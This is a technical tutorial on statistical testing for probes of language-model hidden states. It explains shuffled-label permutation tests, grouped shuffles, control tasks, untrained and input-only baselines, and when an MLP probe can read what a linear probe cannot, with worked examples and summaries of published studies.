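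There are 12,870 ways to assign eight of 16 subjects to a group, so the test used all of them. Each run repeated the selection among all layers and three kinds of activation within each layer, rebuilt the training and test folds, and refitted the probe. The real assignment is one of the 12,870, so the p-value is the share of assignments that score at least as high as it does, with no need to add 1 to the numerator and denominator. Swapping the names of the two groups leaves the score unchanged, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/12,870. An earlier panel with five subjects per group could not give a p-value below 1/126, however many questions each subject had.

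The probes passed this test in all five models, with macro-F1 scores (a measure of classification accuracy that weights both groups equally) of 0.78 to 0.81 and p-values from 0.00155 to 0.00420, or 20 to 54 of the 12,870 label assignments. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad then applied the same test to the difference between a probe trained on activations and one trained on character patterns in the prompt text. The activation probe scored 0.017 to 0.070 higher, but with p-values from 0.177 to 0.440. The hidden states clearly let a probe tell the groups apart, but this experiment gives little reason to think they do so better than the wording of the questions.

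### A probe with 8,192 inputs and 100 examples

In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) had far more coordinates than examples. Llama-3.3-70B had responded to 100 requests that conflicted mildly with commonly trained values, such as a request to write a message with an unkind premise. In 42 cases it asked a clarifying question instead of giving a substantive answer. Jalal-Kamali recorded the 8,192-coordinate hidden state at the last token before each response, at every fourth layer, and trained a logistic regression to predict which kind of response would follow.

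With so many coordinates, a perfect fit to the training labels is not evidence that a layer encodes them, so Jalal-Kamali scored the probe by five-fold cross-validation and chose the penalty by another cross-validation inside each training fold. He repeated the whole procedure on 200 shuffles of the labels per layer. The score was balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing gives 0.5.

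Balanced accuracy was 0.63 at layer 0 and between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. From layer 16 onward, accuracy was higher with the real labels than with any of the 200 shuffles, giving p = 1/201, or about 0.005, at each layer. This is the smallest p-value that 200 shuffles can give, so a Bonferroni correction for 20 layers could not bring it below about 0.10, whatever the real scores were. Taking the maximum over layers within each shuffle would have avoided this problem. But accuracy was above 0.8 at all eleven probed layers from 36 to 76, which doesn't look like the result of picking one layer that scored well by chance.

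The p-values do not show what information the probe uses. Jalal-Kamali trained the same kind of probe on a much smaller model (one billion parameters) that had not produced any of the responses. That probe reached 0.72, presumably because some requests were more ambiguous than others and the small model's hidden states reflect that too. The larger model's probe scored 14 percentage points higher, and this margin is a better guide to what is specific to the larger model than its margin over 0.5.

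### Shuffled R² in published experiments

Two experiments on hidden Markov models show how the chance level depends on the probe's design. A hidden Markov model moves randomly between states that can't be observed and emits a visible symbol at each step. An observer who knows the model's rules can calculate the probability of each hidden state from the symbols so far, and these probabilities are called the belief state. Both experiments fed long strings of these symbols to pretrained language models and probed the language models' own hidden states for the belief state.

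*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* used 4,096 sequences, 80% of them for training, and fitted its ridge probe to the leading principal components of Qwen-3-1.7B's hidden states. With nine components, R² was high in the early and late layers, and with 243 the belief state was almost perfectly decodable from layer 1 onward. For the null test, the researchers shuffled only the training labels, refitted the probe and scored it on test examples with their true labels. This breaks the link between hidden states and labels as well as shuffling every label would, and the real and shuffled probes are scored on the same test set. With one hidden state per training sequence, the least-squares formula gives chance R² values of about −0.003 for nine components and −0.08 for 243, both far below a near-perfect R². The ridge penalty brings them closer to zero.

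*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) used neither the PCA nor the penalty. It fitted ordinary least squares on 1,000 token positions and scored the probe on 4,000 others. Held-out R² was high and exceeded that of probes for shuffled and random belief states. Zero would have been the wrong baseline here, since the chance level with 1,000 training examples is about −0.32 for a hidden state with 4,096 independent coordinates of equal variance. Ordinary shuffling also does not account for the dependence between neighbouring positions in a sequence.

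*Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* gave six language models prompts with worked examples of a task, such as pairing countries with capitals. It used regression to test whether the answer token's hidden state is a weighted sum of the hidden states of the query and the separator between query and answer. Each regression covered one principal component and had two features and 1,000 examples. For each model and task, the paper reports the mean of the three highest R² values over all layers and 30 components. This mean ranged from 0.65 to 0.99 with the correct answers and was 0.01 or 0.02 with shuffled answers. The regressions are small enough to check the shuffled values by hand.

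If R² is computed on the same examples used to fit the regression, a single regression on shuffled answers should have an average R² of 2/999, or 0.002. The reported values are five to ten times higher because of selection. A model with 32 layers has 960 regressions to choose from, and if they were independent, their three highest R² values would average 0.013. The paper applied the same selection to the real and shuffled answers, so the comparison is fair, and chance can't explain the gap between 0.02 and 0.65.

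In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, Zhao (2025) used 636 short sentences, each hand-scored from −5 (despair, self-blame) to 5 (compassion, peace). Zhao fitted ridge probes to vectors from four sentence-embedding models, which turn each sentence into one vector, and to the layer-24 hidden states of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The test statistic was the mean R² over 20 random splits. For each of 200 shuffles, Zhao refitted the probe on the same 20 splits and averaged the R² values, giving 4,000 shuffled fits per model but only 200 shuffled scores. The 4,000 fits should not be treated as independent, because splits of the same shuffled labels share most of their examples.

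The real R² ranged from 0.632 to 0.791 and was higher than every shuffled R² for all five sets of vectors. Zhao had already chosen layer 24 in a sweep, partly by how well the score could be decoded, and did not repeat the sweep for the shuffled runs. Omitting it hardly matters for an R² of 0.778 but could determine the test's result for an R² of 0.02.

### A small p-value is not a large effect

Zhao's five p-values are all 0.00498, the smallest that 200 shuffles allow, even though the probes' R² ranged from 0.63 to 0.79. A probe with an R² of 0.1 might well have had the same p-value. The p-value also doesn't measure how much the hidden states add to simpler sources of information. A probe on the frequencies of words and word pairs, without a language model, reached an R² of 0.444.

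With enough test examples, even a useless probe can score significantly above chance. For example, the heavily penalised elevation probe has an average R² of −0.01 on shuffled labels. With 20,000 test towns instead of 200, the standard deviation of its shuffled scores falls from 0.014 to 0.0014. An R² of −0.005 on the real labels would then be about 3.5 standard deviations above the shuffled mean and would probably beat all 999 shuffles, giving a p-value of 0.001. The association between the hidden states and elevation is real, but guessing the mean would predict a town's elevation better than the probe does.

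A large p-value doesn't indicate the size of the signal either. With a least-squares probe on few examples, the shuffled scores can vary so much that the real score falls among them even when the signal is substantial. Readers can judge both cases if the researcher reports the real R², the mean and standard deviation of the shuffled scores, the number of shuffles, and which choices the shuffled runs repeated.

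## What shuffling the labels does not rule out

A probe can beat all 999 shuffles without having learned anything about the quantity in its labels. This happens when the shuffle breaks up groups of related examples, which makes the real labels easier to predict than the shuffled ones regardless of what the labels mean. It also happens with a correct shuffle if the hidden states predict the labels only through something simple, such as prompt length. A better shuffle fixes the grouping problem, but checking whether prompt length explains the score requires other baselines.

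### Exchangeable labels

The permutation test assumes that the labels are exchangeable, meaning that if they are unrelated to the hidden states, swapping any two of them should give a data set as plausible as the original.

Data from transformers often fail this condition. Tokens from the same text often share a label, and their hidden states are similar because the model mixes information from the same earlier tokens into all of them. Prompts built from one template share most of their wording and sometimes their label. Common words recur across texts, so they appear in both the training and test rows.

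Suppose a researcher has 100 documents of 50 tokens each, and each document has one numerical label, such as its number of readers. She copies the label to all 50 tokens, which gives her 5,000 examples, and picks 4,000 of them at random for training. A typical document then has about 40 training tokens and 10 test tokens. To see how the test can go wrong, assume the labels are random numbers unrelated to the documents.

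Suppose also that the hidden states have 768 independent coordinates, and that half of the variance in each coordinate comes from the document and half from the individual token. Because there are far more coordinates than documents, a linear probe can find weights that give each document its own label. The document part of the hidden states lies in about 100 directions, where its variance is 768/100, or 7.7, times that of the token part. The best weighted sum therefore has an R² of about 0.87, just under 7.7/8.7, and estimating the weights by least squares from 4,000 tokens lowers this to about 0.84. The probe has only learned to recognise documents, but it scores well because the test tokens come from the same documents.

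If the researcher shuffles all the labels freely, the 50 tokens of a document get up to 50 different numbers, so recognising the document no longer helps predict them. The shuffled scores average about −0.24 by the least-squares formula. The real score of 0.84 is higher than every shuffled score, so 999 shuffles give p = 0.001 even though the original labels are pure noise.

### Splitting and shuffling by group

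To fix this, the researcher treats each document as one unit, shuffling the 100 labels among the documents and giving all 50 tokens of a document its new label. With the same token-level split, the shuffled scores now also average about 0.84, so the real score is not unusual.

This already gives a valid test, but a poor one, because a real signal would be hard to distinguish from a chance level of 0.84. She should also split by document, with 80 documents for training and 20 for testing. Recognising a training document then no longer helps the probe, and the score for random labels drops to roughly −0.3, with or without shuffling.

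Splitting by document would not be enough if the labels were still shuffled freely. Free shuffling gives the 1,000 test tokens unrelated labels, so chance effects largely cancel out and the shuffled scores have a standard deviation of only about 0.03. The real labels take only 20 values in the test set, and a score based on 20 random values would have a standard deviation of roughly 0.15. The real score would therefore exceed nearly all the shuffled ones far more often than the p-value suggests.

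For data built from templates, the group is the template or something broader. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) probed language models for factors that people weigh when they assign blame, such as whether someone acted intentionally. Part of their data came from 11 story templates covering eight types of scenario. They trained each probe on seven types and tested it on the eighth, so it could not score well just by matching a familiar plot. They also fitted separate probes for the Chinese and English versions, which kept translations of training stories out of the test set.

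Free shuffling is sufficient when every example comes from its own independent input. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* shuffles belief states freely, which is enough if the probe's data include only one position from each independently generated sequence, but not if they include many positions from the same sequence.

### Labels that change within a sequence

Many targets vary from token to token, so a document has no single label to move to another document. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) handled this by moving whole series of labels. Its experiments used small sequence models, including transformers, on three tasks that require tracking a running state. In Parity, the state is whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In Dyck, it is how many brackets are open, from 0 to 10. In S₃, it is the combined effect of all the rearrangements of three objects so far, which has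 six possible values.

Jiang assigned whole sequences to the training or test set before splitting them into positions. For the control, Jiang gave each sequence the full label series of another sequence and trained a new probe on these labels. Ten shuffles across three training runs gave mean accuracies between 0.498 and 0.502 for Parity, 0.242 and 0.243 for Dyck, and 0.175 and 0.179 for S₃. Probes on the real labels reached 1.000 on Dyck, at least 0.9997 on Parity, and 0.938 on S₃ in the transformer.

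The Dyck figure shows why the series should stay whole. Guessing uniformly among 11 depths would be right 9% of the time, but the control probe was right 24% of the time. Depth depends on position (exactly one bracket is open after the first symbol, for example), so a probe that can detect position can use it to predict depth. Moving the whole series preserves this relation, so the control accuracy includes what position alone contributes. Free shuffling would have removed the relation and set the chance level too low. The difference hardly matters here because the real accuracy is 1.000, but it could change the conclusion for a probe with an accuracy of 0.25.

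Sometimes labels should be shuffled only within a group. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) describes probes that predict which residues of a protein (the amino acids in its chain) line a pocket. The number of these residues varies between proteins, and shuffling within each protein preserves it. Shuffling across proteins would change it, and according to the paper, this would make the significance threshold too low for reasons unrelated to the probe. The within-protein shuffle tests whether the probe can distinguish residues within the same protein. In the example with 100 documents, shuffling within each document would change nothing, because all tokens in a document have the same label.

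The same paper looks for the depth at which pocket information first appears, defined by a run of consecutive layers above their thresholds. Every layer gets the same shuffle, as in the test based on maxima. The paper then tests the scores from each shuffle against thresholds computed from all the other shuffles, and the share of shuffles that produce a false onset estimates the procedure's error rate. This check is useful for any rule more complicated than comparing one score with one list of shuffled scores.

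### Control tasks

Even with the right groups, a significant result shows only that the labels depend on the hidden states in some way. In the elevation example, a probe could predict each country's average, a shortcut that Gurnee and Tegmark considered for latitude. Shuffling the towns' labels removes this shortcut too, so the real probe would pass the test without having found anything specific to the town. Splitting by country would prevent this, but other baselines are needed to find out what else could produce the score.

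A probe that beats the shuffled-label baseline may still have memorised a label for each word. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, checked 17 data sets for probing grammar and meaning. They calculated that exact memorisation could solve 97.11% of the test items in a standard part-of-speech data set, but only 3.35% in a data set on relations between nouns. Splitting the data by document does little to prevent this, because common words occur in almost every document.

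Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure how well a probe can memorise. For part-of-speech tagging, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, in about the same proportions as the real tags, and used that tag wherever the word occurred. No language model can have learned this assignment beforehand, so the probe has to identify each word from its hidden state and memorise its tag. Apart from lucky guesses, it can succeed only on words it saw in training.

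They called the difference between real and control accuracy the probe's selectivity. Their experiments used the first layer of ELMo, an older language model with recurrent layers instead of a transformer's:

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same MLP with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
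| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP probe scored only 0.1 percentage points higher than the linear probe on the real task, but over 21 points higher on the random one. Its advantage on the real task is weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech nonlinearly, because the MLP may just be better at memorising words.

Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not stop the probe from memorising word labels. Researchers use it to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, but memorised labels also work on the test set because the same words occur there. Reducing the MLP to 10 hidden units lowered its control accuracy by 12 points and barely lowered its accuracy on the real task. Stronger weight decay or fewer training sentences could also raise selectivity, the gap between real and control accuracy, but each worked only at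 some settings.

The comparison was less clear on a harder task, in which the probe had to find the word on which another word depends grammatically. The control task linked each word, at random but consistently, to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. An MLP with one hidden layer reached 92.3% on the real task, compared with 89.0% for a bilinear probe, which combines two hidden states through a matrix of weights. But the MLP's control accuracy was 93.0%, so its selectivity was −0.7. Hewitt and Liang still concluded that a bilinear probe misses some information about syntax. After they tuned the probes for selectivity, however, the one-layer MLP reached 90.5% and the bilinear probe 91.0%. Only an MLP with two hidden layers still beat the bilinear probe, at 92.8%.

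If the researcher shuffles part-of-speech tags freely across tokens, "ran" can get a different tag each time it appears, and even a huge probe scores only near chance on unseen tokens. In a control task, "ran" has the same random tag every time, so a probe can score well by memorising which tag goes with each word. The 0.84 for randomly labelled documents is in effect a control-task score, with documents in place of words.

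Control accuracy is therefore not a chance level. Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised its answers, but not that it did, so the MLP's selectivity of −0.7 does not imply that ELMo lacks information about syntax. This kind of control task also requires a data set with repeated items. With 2,000 different towns and one example of each, a probe would have no repeated item to memorise, and any probe's control accuracy would be at chance.

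Selectivity can also change how we interpret a comparison between layers. A linear probe for parts of speech was 0.6 points less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but 5.4 points more selective. The first layer may make word identity easier to recover, which would help the probe even if that layer encoded grammar no better. The Stanford NLP Group's *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt's plain-language account of the work, says the result is consistent with this explanation but leaves open which layer encodes parts of speech better.

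### Untrained networks

A probe may also succeed because the input contains the answer and the network has merely passed it on. Hewitt compares this to training a classifier on a camera's photographs, which would not show that the camera had learned to classify images. A network with random weights can also pass on a lot of information about its input, because different words start with different vectors and random layers rarely make them indistinguishable.

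Researchers measure this contribution by running the same texts through a network with the same architecture but random weights, then fitting the same kind of probe. This probe needs its own search for the ridge penalty because the untrained network's hidden states may vary on a different scale. If the trained network's score is higher, training has made the target easier to decode.

Hewitt and Liang used a partial version of this baseline. They kept ELMo's context-free word vectors but passed them through a recurrent network with random weights. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 96.3% on this network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. With an MLP probe, the untrained network scored slightly higher, at 97.1% compared with 97.0%. Judging by accuracy alone, training the second layer seems to have made almost no difference.

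However, the probes' selectivity was much lower on the untrained network than on ELMo. It was 20.6 rather than 31.4 for the linear probe, and 1.6 rather than 8.8 for the MLP. Hewitt and Liang inferred that the probes on the untrained network relied more on word identity, while those on ELMo had to use grammatical information produced by training.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra tested a similar idea by changing the test data. They compared two trained transformers, BERT and RoBERTa, with randomly initialised copies, then removed every test item that a probe could have solved by exact memorisation. In a data set on dividing sentences into phrases, this cut the linear probe's accuracy by 12% of its original value for trained BERT and by 25% for the random copy. With an MLP probe, the reductions were 10% and 32%. The random copies lost more in 11 of the 17 data sets. In four of the other six, memorisation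 could solve only a small share of the items, so removing those items changed little.

Training may have added something even if an untrained network scores as well as a trained one. Both may be near the highest score that the test data allow, but reach it in different ways. A difference is more likely to appear on a test set without repeated items.

### Input-only baselines

Researchers can also try to predict the labels without the network, using only simple features of the input such as word counts, prompt length or token position. If this works as well as the probe, the probe may only be recovering those features from the hidden states.

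In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) examined prompt length. The language model Qwen3-4B attempted 444 programming problems, and a probe was trained to predict whether the model's first solution to each would pass the tests. The probe used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. Each problem appeared only once, so none was in both the training and test sets. The probe's mean AUROC over 50 random splits was 0.881.

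Prompt length alone reached 0.657, so a probe that had found only length would probably have passed a shuffled-label test easily. To remove length, Di Cicco used linear regression on the training data to predict each of the 2,560 coordinates from it, then subtracted the predictions from the training and test rows. A probe on what remained still reached 0.842.

This subtraction removes only the linear effect of length. A coordinate that rises for both very short and very long prompts would still contain information about length afterwards. This is unlikely to explain the result, because length in any form seems to account for far less than 0.842. In Di Cicco's other comparison, a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a small MLP, which can all fit nonlinear relations, scored between 0.642 and 0.657 from length alone, no better than the linear model.

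Other surface features may explain more of the probe's accuracy. The problems ranged from easy to hard, and their wording may reveal their difficulty. The probe may therefore be predicting success from difficulty, which would be less surprising than detecting whether the model has found a solution. Comparing the probe with a classifier trained on the problem text would help to separate these explanations. Subtracting length can also remove too much, because it takes out some information about difficulty if hard problems tend to have long descriptions.

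Yu and colleagues compared their probes with both a shuffled-label baseline and a text baseline. In all five models, shuffled labels gave accuracy near chance, and the real probes beat them. The text baseline used TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word frequencies and gives more weight to rarer words. The probes beat this baseline across most layers in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, but the paper does not report the same for the two smallest models, which have 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. For those two, the shuffled-label result alone would have made the probes look too good.

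Even the larger models' advantage is open to question. Yu and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step and recorded each model's hidden state just before it gave its judgment. The model could often write about the characters' intentions and duties before that point. The TF-IDF baseline covered only the scenario, and including the model's reasoning too would have made the comparison stricter.

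Simple counts can be a surprisingly strong baseline. Jiang also probed for the type of the most recent unclosed bracket in strings with two types of bracket. At the tested positions, predicting from the current token alone or the position alone gave about 50% accuracy, but predicting from counts of the symbols so far gave 75%. Jiang then built a test set of matched examples with the same counts and the same last four tokens but different answers, on which these baselines score exactly 50%. At the third of four layers, probes reached 96% in transformers trained to predict the bracket type and 54% in transformers trained to predict the nesting depth. Matching is harder with natural text, but where it is possible, researchers don't have to decide how much of a probe's score to subtract for counts.

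Token position can confound a probe's results even after a comparison with an untrained network. An informal forum report from 2026 describes very small transformers trained on web-server logs. Its author publicly predicted that a probe for the number of large responses so far in a session would score at most 0.10 higher on the trained network than on an untrained one. With an MLP probe, the difference was 0.29. But the count can only grow during a session, so token position helps to predict it, and the trained network represented position more sharply than the untrained one.

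The author therefore repeated the comparison at one fixed position and, separately, after regressing out position. The gap stayed above 0.10 both times, and was 0.22 under the strictest control, so position seems to explain only part of the original gap. This is one unreviewed experiment, and the author added the position controls only after seeing the first result, so it is more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence about transformers in general.

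In the table below, a pass means that the real probe scores clearly higher than the baseline.

| Baseline | What it breaks | What it keeps | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free shuffle | All links between hidden states and labels, and any pattern of labels within groups | The overall distribution of labels | Some dependence, provided that the examples are independent |
| Shuffle of whole groups or label series | The link between a group and its labels | The pattern of labels within each group, including effects of position | Dependence that grouping alone does not explain |
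| Shuffle within groups | Which member of a group has which label | Each group's label frequencies | The hidden states distinguish members of the same group |
| Control task | Any meaning in the labels | One consistent label per word | The real task is easier for the probe than memorising random labels |
| Untrained network | Everything the network learned in training | The input and the architecture | Training made the target easier to decode |
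| Input-only baseline | Access to the hidden states | The chosen features, such as word counts, length or position | The hidden states add something to those features |

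## How a small MLP probe reads what a linear probe cannot

A given step in the hidden state changes a linear probe's prediction by the same amount wherever the step begins. Many quantities depend on the hidden state differently, and the simplest example combines two signs.

### Two signs and their product

Suppose a language model's hidden states store two facts about a sentence. The sign $a$ is +1 for a question and −1 for a statement, and the sign $b$ is +1 for English and −1 for French. In the researcher's data, both values of each sign are equally common and the signs are independent. Each has its own direction, $u$ for $a$ and $v$ for $b$:

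$$h = a\,u + b\,v + \text{other content}$$

To keep the arithmetic simple, let $u$ and $v$ be perpendicular unit vectors, and let the other content be perpendicular to both and unrelated to the signs. Then $u \cdot h = a$ and $v \cdot h = b$.

The researcher probes for $a$, the product $ab$, and a random sign $c$ unrelated to the text. The product is +1 when the signs $a$ and $b$ agree and −1 when they differ.

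A linear probe recovers $a$ perfectly with $w = u$. For $ab$, the least-squares weights depend on how the target covaries with the hidden state. Because $a^2$ is always 1,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(ab, a) = \mathbb{E}[a^2 b] - \mathbb{E}[ab]\,\mathbb{E}[a] = \mathbb{E}[b] - 0 = 0$$

and Cov(ab, b) is zero for the same reason. The best weights are therefore all zero, and the best linear probe predicts the mean for every sentence. Its R² is 0, exactly as for $c$, even though $a$ and $b$ together determine $ab$ completely. More data would not help.

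Two ReLU units are enough to compute the product exactly:

$$ab = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-a-b) - 1$$

| a | b | ReLU(a + b) | ReLU(−a − b) | Sum minus 1 | ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | +1 | +1 |

In the MLP probe's formula, the two rows of $W_1$ are $u + v$ and $-(u + v)$, $b_1$ is zero, $w_2$ is (1, 1) and $b_2$ is −1. One unit would not be enough, because its output can only rise or stay level along a single direction. It can separate one row of the table from the other three, but it cannot give the first and last rows the same high value. The best one-unit probe explains a third of the variance of $ab$.

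Real labels also vary in ways that the hidden states cannot explain. If each target includes independent noise with a variance of 0.25, the labels have a total variance of 1.25, because each sign has a variance of 1. Even a probe that knows the sign perfectly then has an R² of only 1 − 0.25/1.25 = 0.8. With unlimited data, the best scores are:

| Target | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 | 0.8 |
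| ab | 0 | 0.8 |
| c | 0 | 0 |

A permutation baseline for the linear probe cannot distinguish $ab$ from $c$, because the probe scores at chance on both. The MLP probe can distinguish them, because it scores above chance only on $ab$. The colour of an Othello piece is also a product of two signs: whether the piece belongs to the player to move, and whose turn it is.

The linear R² of exactly 0 depends on the signs being balanced in the data. If each sign is +1 in 75% of sentences, $b$ is usually +1, so $ab$ usually equals $a$, and the best linear R² for the product, without label noise, rises to 0.40. The R² changes because the researcher has chosen different sentences, even though the model stores the signs in the same way. For this reason, Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation should name the model, the location within it, the definition of the feature and the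 data set.

### Squares, circles and magnitudes

A squared value behaves much like the product. Suppose the hidden state contains a number x, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the target is x². For example, x could measure sentiment from negative to positive, and the target could be how emotional the text is. The covariance of x² with x is zero, so the best linear R² is 0. Two ReLU units can compute |x|, which explains 94% of the variance of x², and more units improve the fit. If the data contain only positive texts, with x between 0 and 1, a straight line also explains 94%.

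An angle is an intermediate case. Suppose the hidden state contains cos θ and sin θ, and the target is θ itself, spread evenly from −π to π. The cosine has no covariance with θ. The sine has a covariance of 1 with θ and a variance of 1/2, so it explains 1²/(1/2) = 2 units of variance. The variance of θ is π²/3, which gives

$$R^2_{\text{linear}} = \frac{2}{\pi^2/3} = \frac{6}{\pi^2} \approx 0.61$$

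The linear probe does well in the middle of the range and badly near the ends. At ±π, the label jumps from one extreme to the other while the hidden state barely changes.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 and Mistral 7B using sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into sums of a few learned directions. They found that the days of the week and the months of the year lie around circles in calendar order. If the days formed a perfect circle and the hidden states carried no other information about them, a linear probe for day numbers from 1 to 7 would have an R² of at most 0.66.

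Engels and colleagues avoided this limit by using a linear map from the first five principal components to predict the cosine and sine of the day's angle. They then changed the day's position on the circle while the model completed prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". In early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the entire hidden state. They call such features linear because a small linear subspace contains them, and nonlinear because that subspace has more than one dimension. A linear probe can read the day's position on the circle but only partly recovers the day's number.

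Engels and colleagues also found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved the hidden state slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced these shifts but reached a different conclusion. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times moved the hidden state by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Moving the hidden state halfway to the next day along the circle changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a move of the same size along a direction outside the weekday plane changed the prediction by one to two hours.

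The time of day was therefore present, but a probe confined to the plane of the circle would have missed 99.8% of the variation among the hours. The figure of 0.66 for day numbers likewise applies only within a plane. If the hidden states form seven clusters whose centres do not all lie in one plane, a linear probe on every coordinate can exceed 0.66, and with enough independent directions it can give each day any number.

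A model can also encode a quantity in the length of a vector. If the vector can point in any direction, every hidden state has an opposite with the same label. Their contributions to a weighted sum cancel, so the best linear R² is 0.

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a layered version of this, which they compared to an onion, in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens. The networks represented each position by a different scale, so the hidden state was roughly a sum of token vectors of decreasing size.

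A one-dimensional onion is easy to work out. Let three independent signs share a single number:

$$x = 4s_1 + 2s_2 + s_3$$

Each of the eight possible values of x, from −7 to 7, identifies all three signs. But the best linear R² is 16/21 = 0.76 for the first sign, 4/21 = 0.19 for the second and 1/21 = 0.05 for the third. An R² of 0.05 would be easy to mistake for a weak signal, although the hidden state determines the third sign completely. That sign switches at every step as x increases, so an MLP probe needs at least six ReLU units to predict it at all eight values.

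Csordás and colleagues tested their onion explanation by editing hidden states and checking whether the network then repeated the edited sequence. With 48 or 64 hidden coordinates, edits that assumed a separate linear subspace for each position never worked, while edits based on the onion worked 83% and 87% of the time. With 512 coordinates or more, the linear edits worked at least 91% of the time. The networks were recurrent (gated recurrent units), not transformers, so the results show that a trained network can learn such a code, but not that large language models commonly do.

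*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) suggests that in models with LayerNorm, a common way of rescaling hidden states, a hidden state's magnitude carries information about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The paper presents this as a working hypothesis that may not apply to models with RMSNorm, the rescaling that many current models use. Dividing each hidden state by its own magnitude before probing removes any information the magnitude carries, but rescaling each coordinate with a mean and standard deviation from the training rows does not.

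### Changing the target instead of the probe

Sometimes a linear probe fails because the target is on the wrong scale. Suppose a hidden state encodes the logarithm of a number perfectly along one direction, and the numbers in the data are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000,000. A linear probe for the logarithm has an R² of 1, but one for the number itself has an R² of at most 0.37, because a straight line fits an exponential curve poorly.

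*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) probed for the base-2 logarithm of numbers in synthetic prompts that mixed ordinary decimals with scientific notation, as in 5.7 × 10². A linear probe on Mistral-7B's hidden states reached an R² above 0.998 for both notations together. A probe trained only on decimals fell to 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation fell to 0.34 on decimals. A single direction therefore works for both notations, but training produced it only when the data included both.

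The R² was 0.51 on numbers in scientific papers. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers play many roles in such texts and that the model may use different subspaces for different roles, in which case one set of weights would not be enough. They propose using a two-layer neural network or several linear probes instead, but did not test either.

Trying a transformed target takes less compute than training an MLP, and the result is easier to interpret. The researcher has to choose the transformation from prior knowledge or by using only the training and validation rows. If the researcher tries the raw value, the logarithm and the square root and keeps the one that scores best, each shuffled run has to repeat that selection procedure. The R² values are not directly comparable across transformations, because each is measured relative to the variance of a different target.

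### Setting up the MLP probe

The MLP probe has more settings to choose than ridge regression, and bad choices can hide a signal. The following settings are a reasonable starting point for a few thousand examples.

| Setting | Starting point | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | One hidden layer | Enough for products, squares, angles and magnitudes |
| Width | 16, 64 or 256 units, chosen on the validation rows | Too few units can miss the pattern and too many overfit |
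| Inputs and target | Rescaled with training means and standard deviations | Keeps large coordinates from dominating the early steps of training |
| Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) | Several values, chosen on the validation rows | Plays the role of λ in ridge regression |
| Early stopping | Stop when the validation error no longer improves | Ends training before the probe memorises the training labels |
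| Random seeds | At least five, averaged | Different starting weights can lead to different solutions |
| Split | The same rows as for the linear probe | Makes the two scores comparable |
| Chance level | Refits of this MLP probe on shuffled labels | The linear probe's chance level does not apply |

The random seed matters even for the product $ab$, because two units can compute it but training may not find the solution. If one unit starts with weights that make its input negative for all four combinations of signs, it always outputs zero and receives no gradient from the training errors. The other unit can then explain at most a third of the variance. A probe with 16 units is much more likely to start with two useful ones, so the width needed in practice is larger than the theoretical minimum.

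The researcher should report the mean score over seeds, or average the seeds' predictions and score the result once. Reporting only the seed that scores best on the test set would be another form of selection. She should use the same rule for the real and shuffled labels. With five seeds, the real labels and 199 shuffles require 1,000 fits, which take a little under three hours at ten seconds each.

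There are three reasons to keep the probe small. A large probe fits more accidental patterns, which lowers its score on unseen examples and can hide a modest signal. It can also memorise labels for repeated inputs, as Hewitt and Liang's control tasks showed. Finally, the more computation a probe can do, the harder it is to tell whether a high score comes from the model's computation or the probe's.

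The size of an MLP probe depends on the dimension of its input as well as its number of hidden units. On a hidden state of 4,096 coordinates, a probe with 64 units has 262,273 parameters, nearly all of them in the first layer. If PCA first reduces the hidden state to 50 components, the same probe has 3,329. This makes training easier, but if PCA discards $u$ or $v$, the MLP cannot recover their product either.

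### Reading the two scores together

The researcher first compares each score with its own shuffled baseline, and only then compares the probes with each other.

| Linear probe | MLP probe | Most likely reading | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above chance | Above chance, about the same score | The target is linearly decodable, with no sign of a further nonlinear part | Use the linear probe |
| Above chance | Above chance, clearly higher score | A linear part and possibly a nonlinear part | Test the gain |
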